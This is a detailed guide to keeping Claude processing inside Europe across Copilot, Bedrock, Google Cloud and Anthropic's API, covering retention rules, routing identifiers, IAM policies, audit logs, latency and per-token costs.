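Microsoft Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Excel and Microsoft's other office software, looks more promising. Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor in January 2026, and Microsoft explained at the time that its usual product terms and data protection addendum would therefore apply to customers. But Microsoft left Claude out of its EU Data Boundary, its commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). Directions on Microsoft (2026) wrote that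 Copilot sent data to Anthropic's servers in AWS or Google data centres, mainly in the United States.

On 5 November, Lamanna (2026), who runs Copilot at Microsoft, promised to end that exception. *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* says that by the end of 2026, organisations in the EU and EFTA will be able to use Claude in Copilot with processing inside the boundary, but it names no data centres. The boundary covers an area somewhat wider than the EU, so Microsoft could keep the promise by processing a German company's requests in Norway or Switzerland. The promise covers only Copilot, so it changes nothing for developers on Foundry.

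Lamanna added that Claude was off by default in the EU and EFTA. This was true of the main setting, but a second setting controlled Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow. Microsoft had turned it on by default for organisations in the EU, EFTA and UK that opened their accounts after 25 March 2026, and the processing took place outside the boundary. A Belgian start-up that joined in April could have been sending its spreadsheets out of the EU without anyone there choosing to.

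The main default changed within days of the announcement. On 9 December, Microsoft will turn Claude on for every EU and EFTA organisation whose administrators have not made a choice, according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026). Microsoft is also retiring the option that limited Claude to the office apps, and will move organisations that use it to "All users" unless they choose another setting first.

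As of 5 December, it is too early to say whether Microsoft has kept the promise, because it has until the end of the month. *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (erik365.blog, 2026), a summary of Microsoft's notice to administrators, says the move starts in early December but gives no completion date.

Neither blog mentions delaying the 9 December change if the move runs late, so Microsoft might turn Claude on for an organisation while its requests still run outside the boundary. Cautious administrators can select "No users" before that date and turn Claude on once Microsoft confirms that the move is complete.

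Claude will also be on by default in Copilot for British organisations, but Microsoft's boundary doesn't include the UK, and Anthropic will process their data in the United States (Constantin, 2026, *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*). A company with offices in London and Dublin may therefore need to decide separately for each office if they have separate Microsoft accounts.

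### Retention terms for Fable and Mythos

Anthropic uses the term Covered Models for models whose abilities are a large step up from earlier generations and could do more harm if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The 30-day retention of prompts and answers that Fable 5 customers had to accept in June is the minimum for all six models, because some kinds of misuse become visible only across many requests. Automated systems check the stored prompts and answers, and Anthropic may keep them longer for a safety investigation or a legal demand.

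The 30-day minimum is the same on every route. The routes differ in how a customer agrees to it and in what else the customer loses:

- **Bedrock.** The customer has to choose a retention mode called `provider_data_share`, which lets Anthropic have the data. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Bedrock otherwise marks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as unavailable and blocks requests to them.
- **Anthropic's API and Claude Platform on AWS.** Eligible customers can ask for zero data retention with other models, which means that Anthropic doesn't keep their prompts and answers. They can't have it in a workspace that has access to a Covered Model.
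- **Claude Enterprise.** The same restriction covers the whole organisation.
- **Foundry.** It covers the customer's Azure subscription.
- **Google Cloud.** Anthropic applies the same 30-day rule and names no separate terms.
- **Copilot.** Fable and Mythos stay off until an administrator turns them on, and the change on 9 December doesn't affect them. Topedia Blog quotes Microsoft's documentation as saying that Anthropic stores the data and that Microsoft's customer agreement doesn't cover it.

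A law firm that uses Opus 5 with zero data retention would lose that protection for its Opus work if it enabled Fable in the same workspace, even for one experiment. The firm can avoid this by creating a separate workspace for Fable.

Copilot customers take on a different risk, because they would need to rely on Anthropic's terms for Fable and Mythos even if they chose Copilot so that Microsoft's contract would cover everything in it.

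Anthropic has loosened the rule somewhat, but the 30-day minimum was still the default in November. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported in September that the company was backing away from the rule after businesses objected, though "drops" overstated the change. Eligible customers can get zero data retention with Fable for their own internal applications, but only for a limited time, and Anthropic may withdraw the offer. Anthropic doesn't mention Mythos in that offer.

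The planned replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic began phasing in this autumn. It lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control. If that infrastructure can be in Frankfurt or Paris, a European customer could solve the storage half of the problem. The other half, where requests are processed, would remain on Bedrock for as long as Europeans can reach Fable only through global routing.

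### Matching the route to the requirement

An organisation can use more than one route, for example Bedrock for customer records and Anthropic's API for public documents. The strictest rule that applies to a set of data should determine the route for that data.

| What the organisation needs | Route to choose | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Processing in one named EU country | Bedrock, in-Region in Ireland or Stockholm | Whether the chosen model has an in-Region option there |
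| Processing anywhere in the EU | Bedrock with EU geographic routing, or the Google-managed version on Google Cloud | On Bedrock, that every request uses an EU profile; on Google Cloud, which countries the endpoint covers |
| AWS as the only data processor | Bedrock | That nobody can turn on Fable or Mythos |
| New features on release day, with no location rule | Anthropic's API, or Claude Platform on AWS to pay through AWS | That no contract with the organisation's own customers promises EU processing |
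| Claude in Word and Excel, with processing in the EU or EFTA | Copilot | Microsoft's confirmation that the move is complete |
| Claude's own apps, with European processing | None yet | Whether Claude Enterprise has gained a European setting |
| Claude for developers on Azure, with European processing | None yet | Whether Foundry has gained a European data zone |
| Fable 5.2 | Any route that sells it | Whether the organisation can accept 30-day retention by Anthropic and processing outside Europe |
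| Processing in the organisation's own data centre | AWS AI Factories | Which models Amazon will install, and at what cost |

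## Keeping requests inside a chosen region on Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock lets European customers limit where Claude runs, but they must set the limit themselves. A request that arrives in Frankfurt may run there, in Spain or in Ohio, depending on a few characters in the model identifier. Any developer can change the identifier, so an organisation with a legal duty to keep requests in a chosen region also needs access rules that block other identifiers and a log that shows where each request ran.

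### The path of one request

Suppose a bank's application asks Opus 5 to summarise a loan file and uses EU geographic routing from Frankfurt.

1. The application sends the prompt over an encrypted connection to bedrock-runtime in Frankfurt, the source Region. The bank can use AWS PrivateLink, a private connection, to keep this traffic off the public internet.
2. Bedrock checks that the caller has permission and looks up the inference profile in the request to see which Regions it may use.
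3. It picks one of them according to capacity and performance at that moment. In this case it picks Spain.
4. The prompt travels to Spain, encrypted, over AWS's own network.
5. Claude processes the prompt in an account that the Bedrock team owns. Anthropic has no access to that account, according to AWS's *Data protection*.
6. The answer returns to Frankfurt, again encrypted, and from there to the application.

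In the destination Region, prompts and answers exist only in memory, according to AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Switzerland*. If the loan file includes a scanned image, the image travels inside the prompt and Bedrock doesn't save a copy in Spain. Encryption protects the text only in transit, because Claude has to process it unencrypted. The bank should therefore record Spain as a processing location, even though Bedrock stores nothing there.

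The logs stay in Frankfurt. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records who made each call, when, and with which model, but not the text of prompts or answers. Customers can look back only 90 days unless they set up longer storage, so a bank with a yearly audit should do this at the start. A separate feature, model invocation logging, saves full prompts and answers. It is off until the customer turns it on, and it also writes only to the source Region.

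AWS normally stores nothing in the destination Region, but abuse detection is an exception. With Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days in the Region where inference ran, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Europeans can use these models only through global routing, so AWS could process a prompt from Frankfurt in Ohio and store it there. With any model, AWS may also store and review an image that appears to show child sexual abuse, and may report it to an American clearing house.

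In June, Anthropic could keep the stored Fable data. By late October, AWS had introduced a retention mode called `aws_review`, in which AWS stores the data and its staff may review it, but Anthropic doesn't receive it. The older mode, `provider_data_share`, still gives access to the models but no longer shares anything with Anthropic. An organisation that rejected Fable on Bedrock because of the data sharing could reconsider, but the location problem remains.

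### What the identifier permits

The prefix of the model identifier sets the area in which Bedrock may run the request.

| Identifier | Where Claude may run |
|---|---|
| `anthropic.claude-opus-5` | Only in the Region that receives the request, if AWS offers the model in-Region there |
| `eu.anthropic.claude-opus-5` | In the EU group |
| `global.anthropic.claude-opus-5` | In any supported commercial Region in the world |
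| An application inference profile | In the same area as the model or profile that the customer copied to make it |

Customers create application inference profiles from either a model in a single Region or one of AWS's ready-made profiles. The identifier of an application inference profile contains neither `eu.` nor `global.`, so it doesn't show whether the profile keeps requests in London or can send them to any continent. The `GetInferenceProfile` command shows where the profile can send requests.

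AWS promises in *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* that the list of Regions in a geographic profile will never change. To add a Region, AWS would publish a new profile with a new identifier. Global profiles can grow without notice as AWS adds Regions.

If the April expansion puts machines in a Region that AWS later adds to the EU group, customers on EU routing will have to change their identifier to benefit. The promise also doesn't prevent AWS from withdrawing a profile, as it did with the EU profile for Fable 5.

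### Which Regions the EU group contains

On 3 November, AWS listed these destinations for Opus 5:

| Source Region | Where `eu.` requests may run |
|---|---|
| Frankfurt (eu-central-1), Stockholm (eu-north-1), Milan (eu-south-1), Spain (eu-south-2), Ireland (eu-west-1) or Paris (eu-west-3) | Any of these six Regions |
| Zurich (eu-central-2) | The same six, or Zurich |
| London (eu-west-2) | The same six, or London |

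Requests from London and Zurich can therefore run in the EU, but requests from the EU never run in London or Zurich. Bedrock also doesn't send requests between London and Zurich. AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Europe* gives the same rule for EU profiles in general.

The `eu.` prefix alone therefore does not guarantee processing in the EU. A British insurer that calls `eu.anthropic.claude-opus-5` from London may have its requests processed there, outside the EU. If it has promised a client EU-only processing, it should call from one of the six EU Regions. AWS warns customers with residency requirements not to rely on the prefix alone, because the destinations can depend on the source Region.

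### Setting the limit

1. **Choose the narrowest area that the duty requires.** If the rule is "inside the EU", EU routing is enough. AWS recommends single-Region inference only for customers whose rule names a Region.
2. **Check that the model supports it.** After finding the model in AWS's table, run `GetInferenceProfile` from every Region that the application will call. Read the list of models in the reply and not the description above it. In AWS's example from Zurich, the description names six Regions, while the list has seven and includes Zurich.
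3. **Set the identifier and the source Region.** Put both in a configuration that the organisation controls, so that they don't depend on each developer's laptop.
4. **Block everything else.** Access rules should reject a request that uses the wrong profile, even if the developer chose it by accident.
5. **Confirm where requests ran.** Send test requests and look for the processing Region in CloudTrail.

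Step 4 uses IAM, the AWS system that controls what each user and application may do. This policy lets the bank's application use Opus 5 only through the EU profile in Frankfurt. It adapts an American example from AWS. The `Sid` lines describe what each part does.

```json
[
  {
    "Sid": "UseOnlyTheEUProfileFromFrankfurt",
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel*",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-central-1:123456789012:inference-profile/eu.anthropic.claude-opus-5"
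  },
  {
    "Sid": "RunInTheSixRegionsOnlyThroughThatProfile",
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel*",
    "Resource": [
      "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-central-1::foundation-model/anthropic.claude-opus-5",
      "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-north-1::foundation-model/anthropic.claude-opus-5",
      "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-south-1::foundation-model/anthropic.claude-opus-5",
      "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-south-2::foundation-model/anthropic.claude-opus-5",
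      "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-west-1::foundation-model/anthropic.claude-opus-5",
      "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-west-3::foundation-model/anthropic.claude-opus-5"
    ],
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "bedrock:InferenceProfileArn": "arn:aws:bedrock:eu-central-1:123456789012:inference-profile/eu.anthropic.claude-opus-5"
      }
    }
  }
]
```

These are the policy's two statements, without the standard wrapper that AWS requires. The second is necessary because IAM checks permission for the model in each Region that Bedrock may use. Its condition stops the application from calling the model in those Regions in any other way.

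IAM denies any request that no policy allows, but it combines the permissions from separate policies. If an administrator later gives the same application a broad Bedrock policy, global routing will work again. A service control policy (SCP) prevents this by limiting the permissions available in all of the organisation's accounts, and it can use the same condition to deny profiles whose names begin with `global.`. The SCP should also restrict who may create application inference profiles, since a developer could copy a global profile under another name.

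Customers can't use service control policies (SCPs) to remove individual Regions from the EU group. If an SCP blocks even one destination Region, EU-routed requests fail, including those that could have run elsewhere in the group. This affects organisations that block every Region they don't use. For example, a company that works only in Frankfurt may have blocked Spain. AWS also routes requests to Regions that the customer has never enabled, so leaving a Region disabled in the account settings doesn't exclude it.

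The bedrock-mantle endpoint needs its own rules, because its permissions begin with `bedrock-mantle:` and the policy above doesn't cover them. On that endpoint, IAM grants access to a project (a subdivision of the account), not to a model. A user's policy can still restrict the Region, but AWS recommends an SCP to control which models people use.

Another SCP can require zero data retention, which also keeps Fable 5 and 5.1 unavailable. AWS's example stops anyone from choosing a retention mode other than `none`. It blocks changes but leaves existing settings in place, so administrators should first check that no account already uses a different mode. They have to check each Region separately, because each retention setting applies to only one Region.

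### Reading the audit log

AWS published a log entry for a Sonnet 4.5 request that a customer sent to Zurich in October 2025. These are the fields that matter for location:

| Field | Value | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| `eventName` | `ConverseStream` | The application asked for an answer and received it piece by piece |
| `awsRegion` | `eu-central-2` | Zurich received the request |
| `modelId` | Ends in `eu.anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0` | The request used the EU profile |
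| `inferenceRegion` | `eu-south-2` | Claude ran in Spain |

An auditor who looked only at `awsRegion` would conclude that Claude had run in Switzerland. The region where it actually ran is in the `inferenceRegion` field, under `additionalEventData`.

CloudTrail records inference on bedrock-runtime by default at no charge. On bedrock-mantle, customers have to turn on logging and pay for it, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. In Ireland and Stockholm, in-Region inference for current Claude models works only through bedrock-mantle, so customers who must keep requests within either Region should turn on logging before their first real request. Otherwise, CloudTrail won't record their inference requests. Searches and alerts that filter for `bedrock.amazonaws.com` also miss bedrock-mantle entries, because their source is `bedrock-mantle.amazonaws.com`.

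### Claude Code in London

A global organisation headquartered in the United States wanted its engineers to use Claude Code and required inference to run in London. Its compliance team wanted prompts, answers and everything in between to stay in the London Region, so calling Claude from London was not enough. AWS architect Zaid Barkat describes the solution in AWS's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (August 2026), without naming the customer.

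The team first tried bedrock-mantle, which needs less setup. In Ireland, a developer only has to set the Region and choose a model, and inference stays there. London had no in-Region option on that endpoint, only EU and global routing. Under EU routing, Bedrock could have processed a London request in Frankfurt, Ireland or Paris.

The team then turned to bedrock-runtime, where London had in-Region inference for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. But for some models, Bedrock rejects the plain identifier with an error that on-demand throughput isn't supported, and requires an inference profile instead. All of AWS's ready-made profiles route requests across Regions.

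The team solved the problem by creating an application inference profile for each model, with the London copy of the model as the source, so that each profile could route requests only to London. Barkat estimates that this took about five extra minutes per model. The team then added the two profile identifiers to Claude Code's settings and attached an IAM policy that listed only those profiles and the London models behind them. A condition on `aws:RequestedRegion` also blocked calls to any other Region.

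The same method would not keep Opus 5 requests in Frankfurt. AWS offers the model there only through cross-Region profiles, so an application profile would have to copy one of those and would inherit its whole list of Regions.

AWS proposes three checks in CloudTrail to show compliance. Every entry's `awsRegion` must be London, the same search in every other Region must return no entries, and every refused request must come from a deliberate test.

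The first two checks prove only that the engineers called Claude from London, which the compliance team had said was not enough. CloudTrail writes an entry only in the source Region, so both checks would also pass if Claude Code had used the EU profile by mistake and every request had run in Paris.

The rest of the setup provides better evidence. Each log entry identifies the application profile, `GetInferenceProfile` shows that the profile leads only to the London model, and the policy allows nothing else. An organisation that copies this design should save a dated copy of the profile's details and the policy for its auditor, and search the log for any entry whose `inferenceRegion` is not London. AWS's sample entries for single-Region requests don't show that field, so an entry without it is not necessarily a problem.

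The search command in the post also needs correcting because it looks only for `InvokeModel` events. Claude Code normally streams its answers, and CloudTrail records streamed requests as `InvokeModelWithResponseStream`. If the search finds nothing, the wrong event name is a more likely cause than logging being off, which is the explanation Barkat suggests.

According to AWS's November table, the customer could later upgrade from Opus 4.6 directly to 5.5 and keep inference in London, but could not keep it there with 4.7, 4.8 or 5.

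### How the limit fails

| What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| A global profile is still the default | `modelId` contains `global.`, or `inferenceRegion` is outside the permitted area |
| A tool has no valid Region setting | Entries appear in N. Virginia's log and not in the European one |
| A tool calls a second model | The log contains a model that nobody chose, or refused requests that nobody meant to send |
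| A newer model has no in-Region option | bedrock-runtime returns the on-demand throughput error, or bedrock-mantle returns a 400 error that names the model |
| Web search or a connector sends data elsewhere | The Claude entries look normal, and only the organisation's network logs or the other service's records show the transfer |
| A single Region is full, or the customer has reached its quota | Bedrock rejects requests, or answers start late |

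Developers often add a global profile to an application as a quick fix for an error. Braintrust, which sells software for testing AI applications, covers the London team's error in its help page *Bedrock model variations for on-demand throughput*. The page's example of a working identifier begins with `global.`. This fixes the error, and a developer without a location rule has no reason to look further. An application profile copied from a global one is harder to spot because `modelId` won't contain `global`.

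Claude Code's defaults can also send requests outside Europe. According to Anthropic, it uses N. Virginia if no valid Region is set. A stray space in the Region's name is enough to make the setting invalid. Anthropic's troubleshooting tips also include switching to N. Virginia. The `/status` command shows which Region Claude Code is using, and a policy with the `aws:RequestedRegion` condition blocks requests to the wrong Region.

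Users can set Claude Code's preferred prefix to `eu`, but Anthropic calls this setting "a preference, not a guarantee". If a model has no EU profile, Claude Code uses any other profile it finds for that model. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* lists global and US profiles for Fable 5.2 but no EU one, so Europeans can use it there only with global routing.

The second model is easy to overlook because users don't see it. Claude Code sends small background jobs, such as naming a session, to a built-in Sonnet model unless the user or administrator chooses another. It can also switch models mid-session if Bedrock refuses the first. Administrators should set a fixed identifier for each model family in Claude Code's managed settings, which apply to everyone. They can also set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_MODEL_ACCESS_FALLBACK=1` and remove any list of fallback models, so that a refused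 request fails and someone investigates.

A company that runs Opus 5 entirely in Ireland would lose that option by upgrading to Opus 5.5. Newer models may also lack EU routing. AWS warns that at least one of Opus 5's profiles belongs to a class that may not get newer models, so customers should check whether the EU profile is in that class before depending on it.

Bedrock's routing rules cover inference, not the other services an application contacts. Claude Code's own web search doesn't work on Bedrock, so it can't send data outside the region. But the bedrock-mantle endpoint offers ready-made tools, including web search, according to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. An organisation that uses this endpoint to keep inference in Ireland should find out where the search service runs before allowing it, since a search query can contain a client's name. Connectors to services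 such as Slack need the same check.

The two endpoints behave differently when a Region is full. On bedrock-runtime, each customer has a fixed quota of requests and tokens (pieces of text) per minute and can ask AWS to raise it. On bedrock-mantle, Bedrock may hold a request in a queue until there is room. Customers can't reserve capacity for Opus 5, because AWS doesn't offer its Reserved tier for that model.

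Developers commonly handle such errors by resending the request through a wider profile. If a location rule applies, the application should instead wait or use a second model that meets the same rule. Otherwise, requests will leave the permitted area at the busiest times of day, and a test run when traffic is low won't reveal the problem.

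## Estimating speed and cost

Keeping Claude's processing in Europe adds 10% to the price of each token on Bedrock. It makes little difference to speed for most uses, because Claude takes seconds to write an answer and a signal crosses Europe in hundredths of a second. A strict location limit can have much larger effects, because it leaves Bedrock fewer machines to choose from at busy times and can rule out the cheapest or fastest models.

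### The four parts of response time

| Part | What it depends on | What changes if Claude runs in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Network travel | The distance between the application, the source Region and the destination Region | A European application avoids the trip to another continent |
| Waiting for capacity | How busy the permitted Regions are | The wait may be longer or shorter |
| Reading the prompt | The length of the prompt, and whether Bedrock has part of it cached | Nothing, on the same chips |
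| Generating the answer | The length of the answer, and how many tokens Claude produces per second | Nothing, on the same chips |

The first three parts make up the time to first token, which is how long a user waits for text to appear if the application shows the answer as Claude writes it. AWS doesn't say which chips Claude uses in each Region, so reading and generation speeds could differ somewhat between, say, Stockholm and Ohio.

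### How much distance adds

AWS gives typical network latencies from Zurich to the six EU Regions, taken from its monitoring tool. The table applies them to two cases. In the first, Claude writes a 500-token answer, which takes about 8.3 seconds at an assumed 60 tokens per second. In the second, an agent (a program that calls Claude repeatedly to complete a task) makes 200 calls one after another.

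| Trip | Latency | Share of an 8.3-second answer | Added to 200 calls in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich to Milan | 5 ms | 0.06% | 1.0 seconds |
| Zurich to Frankfurt | 7 ms | 0.08% | 1.4 seconds |
| Zurich to Paris | 10 ms | 0.12% | 2.0 seconds |
| Zurich to Ireland | 27 ms | 0.32% | 5.4 seconds |
| Zurich to Stockholm | 27 ms | 0.32% | 5.4 seconds |
| Zurich to Spain | 29 ms | 0.35% | 5.8 seconds |
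| Frankfurt to N. Virginia | 90 ms (assumed) | 1.1% | 18 seconds |

AWS doesn't specify whether its figures are one-way or round-trip, but they are probably round-trip. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. Milan is a little over 200 kilometres from Zurich, so a round trip takes at least 2 ms, and 5 ms is reasonable for cables that don't run straight. If 5 ms were the one-way time, the cable would have to be about 1,000 kilometres long. Even if the figures are one-way, the round trip to Spain would take only 58 ms.

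The transatlantic figure of 90 ms is an estimate based on the same reasoning. Frankfurt and N. Virginia are about 6,500 kilometres apart, so a round trip takes at least 65 ms, and the other 25 ms allows for a longer cable route.

How much 18 seconds matters depends on how long the agent's calls take. If each call takes three seconds, the task takes ten minutes and distance adds 3%. If each call takes half a second to return a one-word label, the task takes 100 seconds and distance adds 18%. Adding more calls doesn't change these percentages, because the work and the delay grow in proportion. Distance therefore matters most for chains of short calls, especially when someone is waiting for the result.

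Network delay also matters for voice assistants, because callers notice the silence before the first words more than the total length of the answer. If an assistant has to start speaking within 800 ms, a round trip across the Atlantic uses 11% of that time, while one from Zurich to Spain uses less than 4%. Speech recognition and the synthetic voice are often separate services, and each one that runs overseas adds another round trip.

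For a chat assistant, a document summary or an overnight report, few users would notice any of the delays in the table.

Opening a new connection for every request can add more delay than distance does. An encrypted connection typically takes two round trips to set up before the application can send anything. That would add about 180 ms to each request from an application in Germany that calls N. Virginia directly. If the application calls Frankfurt with global routing instead, the setup trips are short, though the request and the answer may still have to cross the ocean.

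### Bigger influences on speed

Choosing a different model can change response time far more than choosing a different Region. Claude models from version 4.7 onward divide text into tokens differently, producing about 30% more tokens for the same text, according to an earlier copy of Anthropic's *Pricing*. An answer of 500 tokens from Opus 4.6 would be about 650 tokens from Opus 5.5. At 60 tokens per second, it would take 10.8 seconds instead of 8.3, and the extra 2.5 seconds is more than 80 times the latency from Zurich to Spain. Opus 5.5 may also generate tokens at a different speed, so customers should compare the time for a whole answer, not only tokens per second.

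Anthropic also sells a fast mode, which produces up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second. For Opus 5.5 it costs twice the normal price. At the full speed-up, the 500-token answer would take 3.3 seconds instead of 8.3.

Customers who need European processing can't buy fast mode for Opus 5.5. Anthropic offers it through its own API, the Anthropic-managed version on Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry, all of which process requests either in the United States or worldwide. For an application that writes long answers while people wait, not having fast mode could slow responses more than any other effect of requiring European processing.

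### Why free capacity can matter more than distance

Suppose Frankfurt is busy and a request would wait two seconds for a machine there, while Spain has one free. Sending the request to Spain would add a few hundredths of a second and save almost two seconds. On speed alone, even sending it to Ohio would be worthwhile. With in-Region inference, Bedrock can't send the request to another Region.

In March, AWS ranked the three routing options by throughput, with in-Region lowest, geographic higher and global highest. It gave no figures, so customers can't tell from the ranking how many more requests EU routing would handle. The November version of the table omits the ranking.

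AWS also acknowledges that Bedrock may restrict requests at peak times. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) recommends cross-Region routing to absorb sudden bursts of traffic. Anthropic likewise promises "maximum uptime" for global endpoints.

When Google introduced pooled EU endpoints for Claude, Google engineer Tao Li described single-region endpoints as best for low latency and pooled endpoints as a way to improve reliability. A single region keeps network travel short, but this only helps if that region has a machine free. Google has since stopped offering single-region endpoints for new models. According to Anthropic's November pricing page, they cover only Sonnet 4.6 and earlier in the Google-managed version.

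A customer who uses only one Region also depends on it staying up. If Bedrock fails in Ireland, an application that runs Opus 5 in-Region there stops working until service returns or the customer switches to Stockholm, which the customer's location rule may not allow.

EU routing protects against a shortage of machines in one Region, but not fully against an outage. The application still sends every request to its source Region, so if Bedrock's endpoint in Frankfurt is down, requests sent there fail even if machines in Paris and Milan are free. An important application should be able to call a second source Region, which the access rules described earlier must also permit.

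### Quotas and reserved capacity

Paying more for a European location doesn't reserve any capacity for the customer, but AWS sells reserved capacity separately for some older models. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Reserved Tier available now for Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), customers can reserve a number of tokens per minute on Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 for one or three months at a fixed monthly price. Requests beyond the reserved amount go to the ordinary pay-as-you-go service.

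Opus 5 customers can't reserve capacity or buy AWS's Priority tier, which AWS describes as having the fastest response times. They can still get more work out of their existing quota.

AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* explains how to calculate the tokens that count toward a quota:

tokens counted = input + cache writes + (output × burndown rate)

The burndown rate is 5 for Sonnet 4.5 and three older models, and 1 for all others. A request with 6,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens uses 11,000 tokens of quota on Sonnet 4.5 and 7,000 on Opus 5. Tokens that Bedrock reads from its cache don't count toward the quota. If 5,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the Opus 5 request uses 2,000 tokens, and the same quota allows 3.5 times as many requests.

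Global routing has its own quotas on Bedrock. A company that has reached its EU limit may still have global quota left for public documents and other data without a location rule. Anthropic's own API has one set of rate limits for all locations, so switching between US-only and global processing doesn't raise the limit.

### Prices for each routing option

Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card that took effect on 31 August, lists the same Bedrock price for in-Region and geographic routing, 10% above the global price. The table gives input and then output prices in dollars per million tokens.

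| Model | Global | EU geographic | In-Region, where Europe has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Not offered | Not offered |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $4.40 / $22 | $4.40 / $22 (London) |
| Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $5.50 / $27.50 | $5.50 / $27.50 (Ireland, Stockholm) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $2.20 / $11 | Not offered |
| Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 | $2.20 / $11 | $2.20 / $11 (Ireland, Stockholm, London) |
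| Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.11 / $0.55 | Not offered |
| Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $1.10 / $5.50 | $1.10 / $5.50 (Ireland, Stockholm) |

The rate card is older than Fable 5.2 and the 5.5 models, so the global prices given here for those models are Anthropic's current base prices. Their EU prices add the 10% that Anthropic says applies to regional endpoints on Bedrock for every model from version 4.5 on. *AWS Bedrock*, a price list from EUrouter, a reseller that keeps requests in the EU, has the same EU prices for all three 5.5 models. AWS sends the bill, so customers should confirm the figures on its price page before signing a contract.

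AWS says that cross-Region routing has no surcharge and that global routing saves about 10%. Both statements fit these prices, since EU routing costs the same as in-Region inference and global routing costs 9.1% less ($5 rather than $5.50).

American customers also pay the 10% premium if they keep requests in the United States, and Google Cloud's rate card has the same premium for regional and multi-region endpoints. Some other developers' models cost more in Europe than in the United States. AWS's August price page lists Devstral 2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, at $0.40 per million input tokens in the United States, $0.48 in Ireland and $0.62 in London. Anthropic's rate card has no such difference between London and Ireland.

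The premium also predates the April agreement, which has not reduced it so far. Anthropic listed it in October 2025, when it applied to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

### A monthly bill

Suppose an insurer in Dublin uses Opus 5 to answer 100,000 staff questions a month. Each prompt has 6,000 tokens, most of them instructions and policy wording, and each answer has 1,000. That makes 600 million input tokens and 100 million output tokens a month.

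| Option | Input | Output | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, global | $3,000 | $2,500 | $5,500 |
| Bedrock, EU geographic | $3,300 | $2,750 | $6,050 |
| Bedrock, in-Region in Ireland | $3,300 | $2,750 | $6,050 |
| Anthropic's API, global | $3,000 | $2,500 | $5,500 |
| Anthropic's API, US-only | $3,300 | $2,750 | $6,050 |

The insurer pays $550 a month more to keep processing in the EU, and the same amount to keep it in Ireland specifically. At equal prices, EU routing is the better choice unless the insurer's rule names a country.

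Anthropic charges the same $550 on its own platform to keep inference in the United States, because it multiplies every token price by 1.1 for US-only inference. The multiplier also applies on Claude Platform on AWS.

Caching would save the insurer more than global routing would. If 5,000 of the 6,000 input tokens are the same in every prompt and requests arrive often enough to keep them cached, Bedrock charges $0.55 per million for those tokens instead of $5.50. The EU bill falls from $6,050 to about $3,575, plus a small charge for writing to the cache. The saving might be smaller under cross-Region routing if a request reaches a Region that hasn't cached the shared text. The insurer can check how many cached tokens its real requests use.

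Work that can wait costs half as much when processed in a batch. Batching the whole month's work with EU routing would cost $3,025, well below the normal global price. This would suit an overnight review of old claims, but not staff who need answers immediately.

### When the location rule determines the model

For some customers, the 10% premium is a small part of what a location rule costs. A company that must process data in one EU country can't use any 5.5 model on Bedrock. The next table shows what the insurer's workload would cost on the newest model in each line under the two rules.

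| Line | One EU country | Anywhere in the EU group |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus 5: $6,050 | Opus 5.5: $4,840 |
| Sonnet | Sonnet 5: $2,420 | Sonnet 5.5: $2,420 |
| Haiku | Haiku 4.5: about $930 | Haiku 5.5: $121 |

The Haiku 4.5 figure accounts for that model's older tokenizer, which would divide the same text into fewer tokens. Even so, the small model costs more than seven times as much under the one-country rule. With Opus, the rule adds $1,210 a month, more than twice the premium for EU processing. With Sonnet, the rule adds no cost, but the company still gets the older model.

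AWS can raise the price of an old model before retiring it. From December 2025, it charged extended-access prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens in Frankfurt and several other Regions. A customer who kept using the model to stay in Frankfurt would have paid more per token than for Opus 5 in Ireland.

An upgrade can also raise costs even when the list price falls. For an organisation that runs Opus 4.6 entirely in London, Opus 5.5 is 20% cheaper per token, but the same text becomes about 30% more tokens, so the bill for the same prompts and answers would rise by about 4%.

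### Measuring latency before committing

AWS's latencies from Zurich cover the network only, so they can't tell a customer how long Claude will take to respond on a busy afternoon. A customer can find out with a week of tests:

1. **Use realistic but invented prompts.** They should match the length of real ones and contain no personal data, because requests under global routing may leave Europe. Set the same limit on answer length for every test.
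2. **Run the test where the application will run.** A laptop on office Wi-Fi adds delays of its own. Keep the connection open between requests.
3. **Compare the routing options side by side.** Alternate between them within the same few minutes, so that a busy period affects all of them equally.
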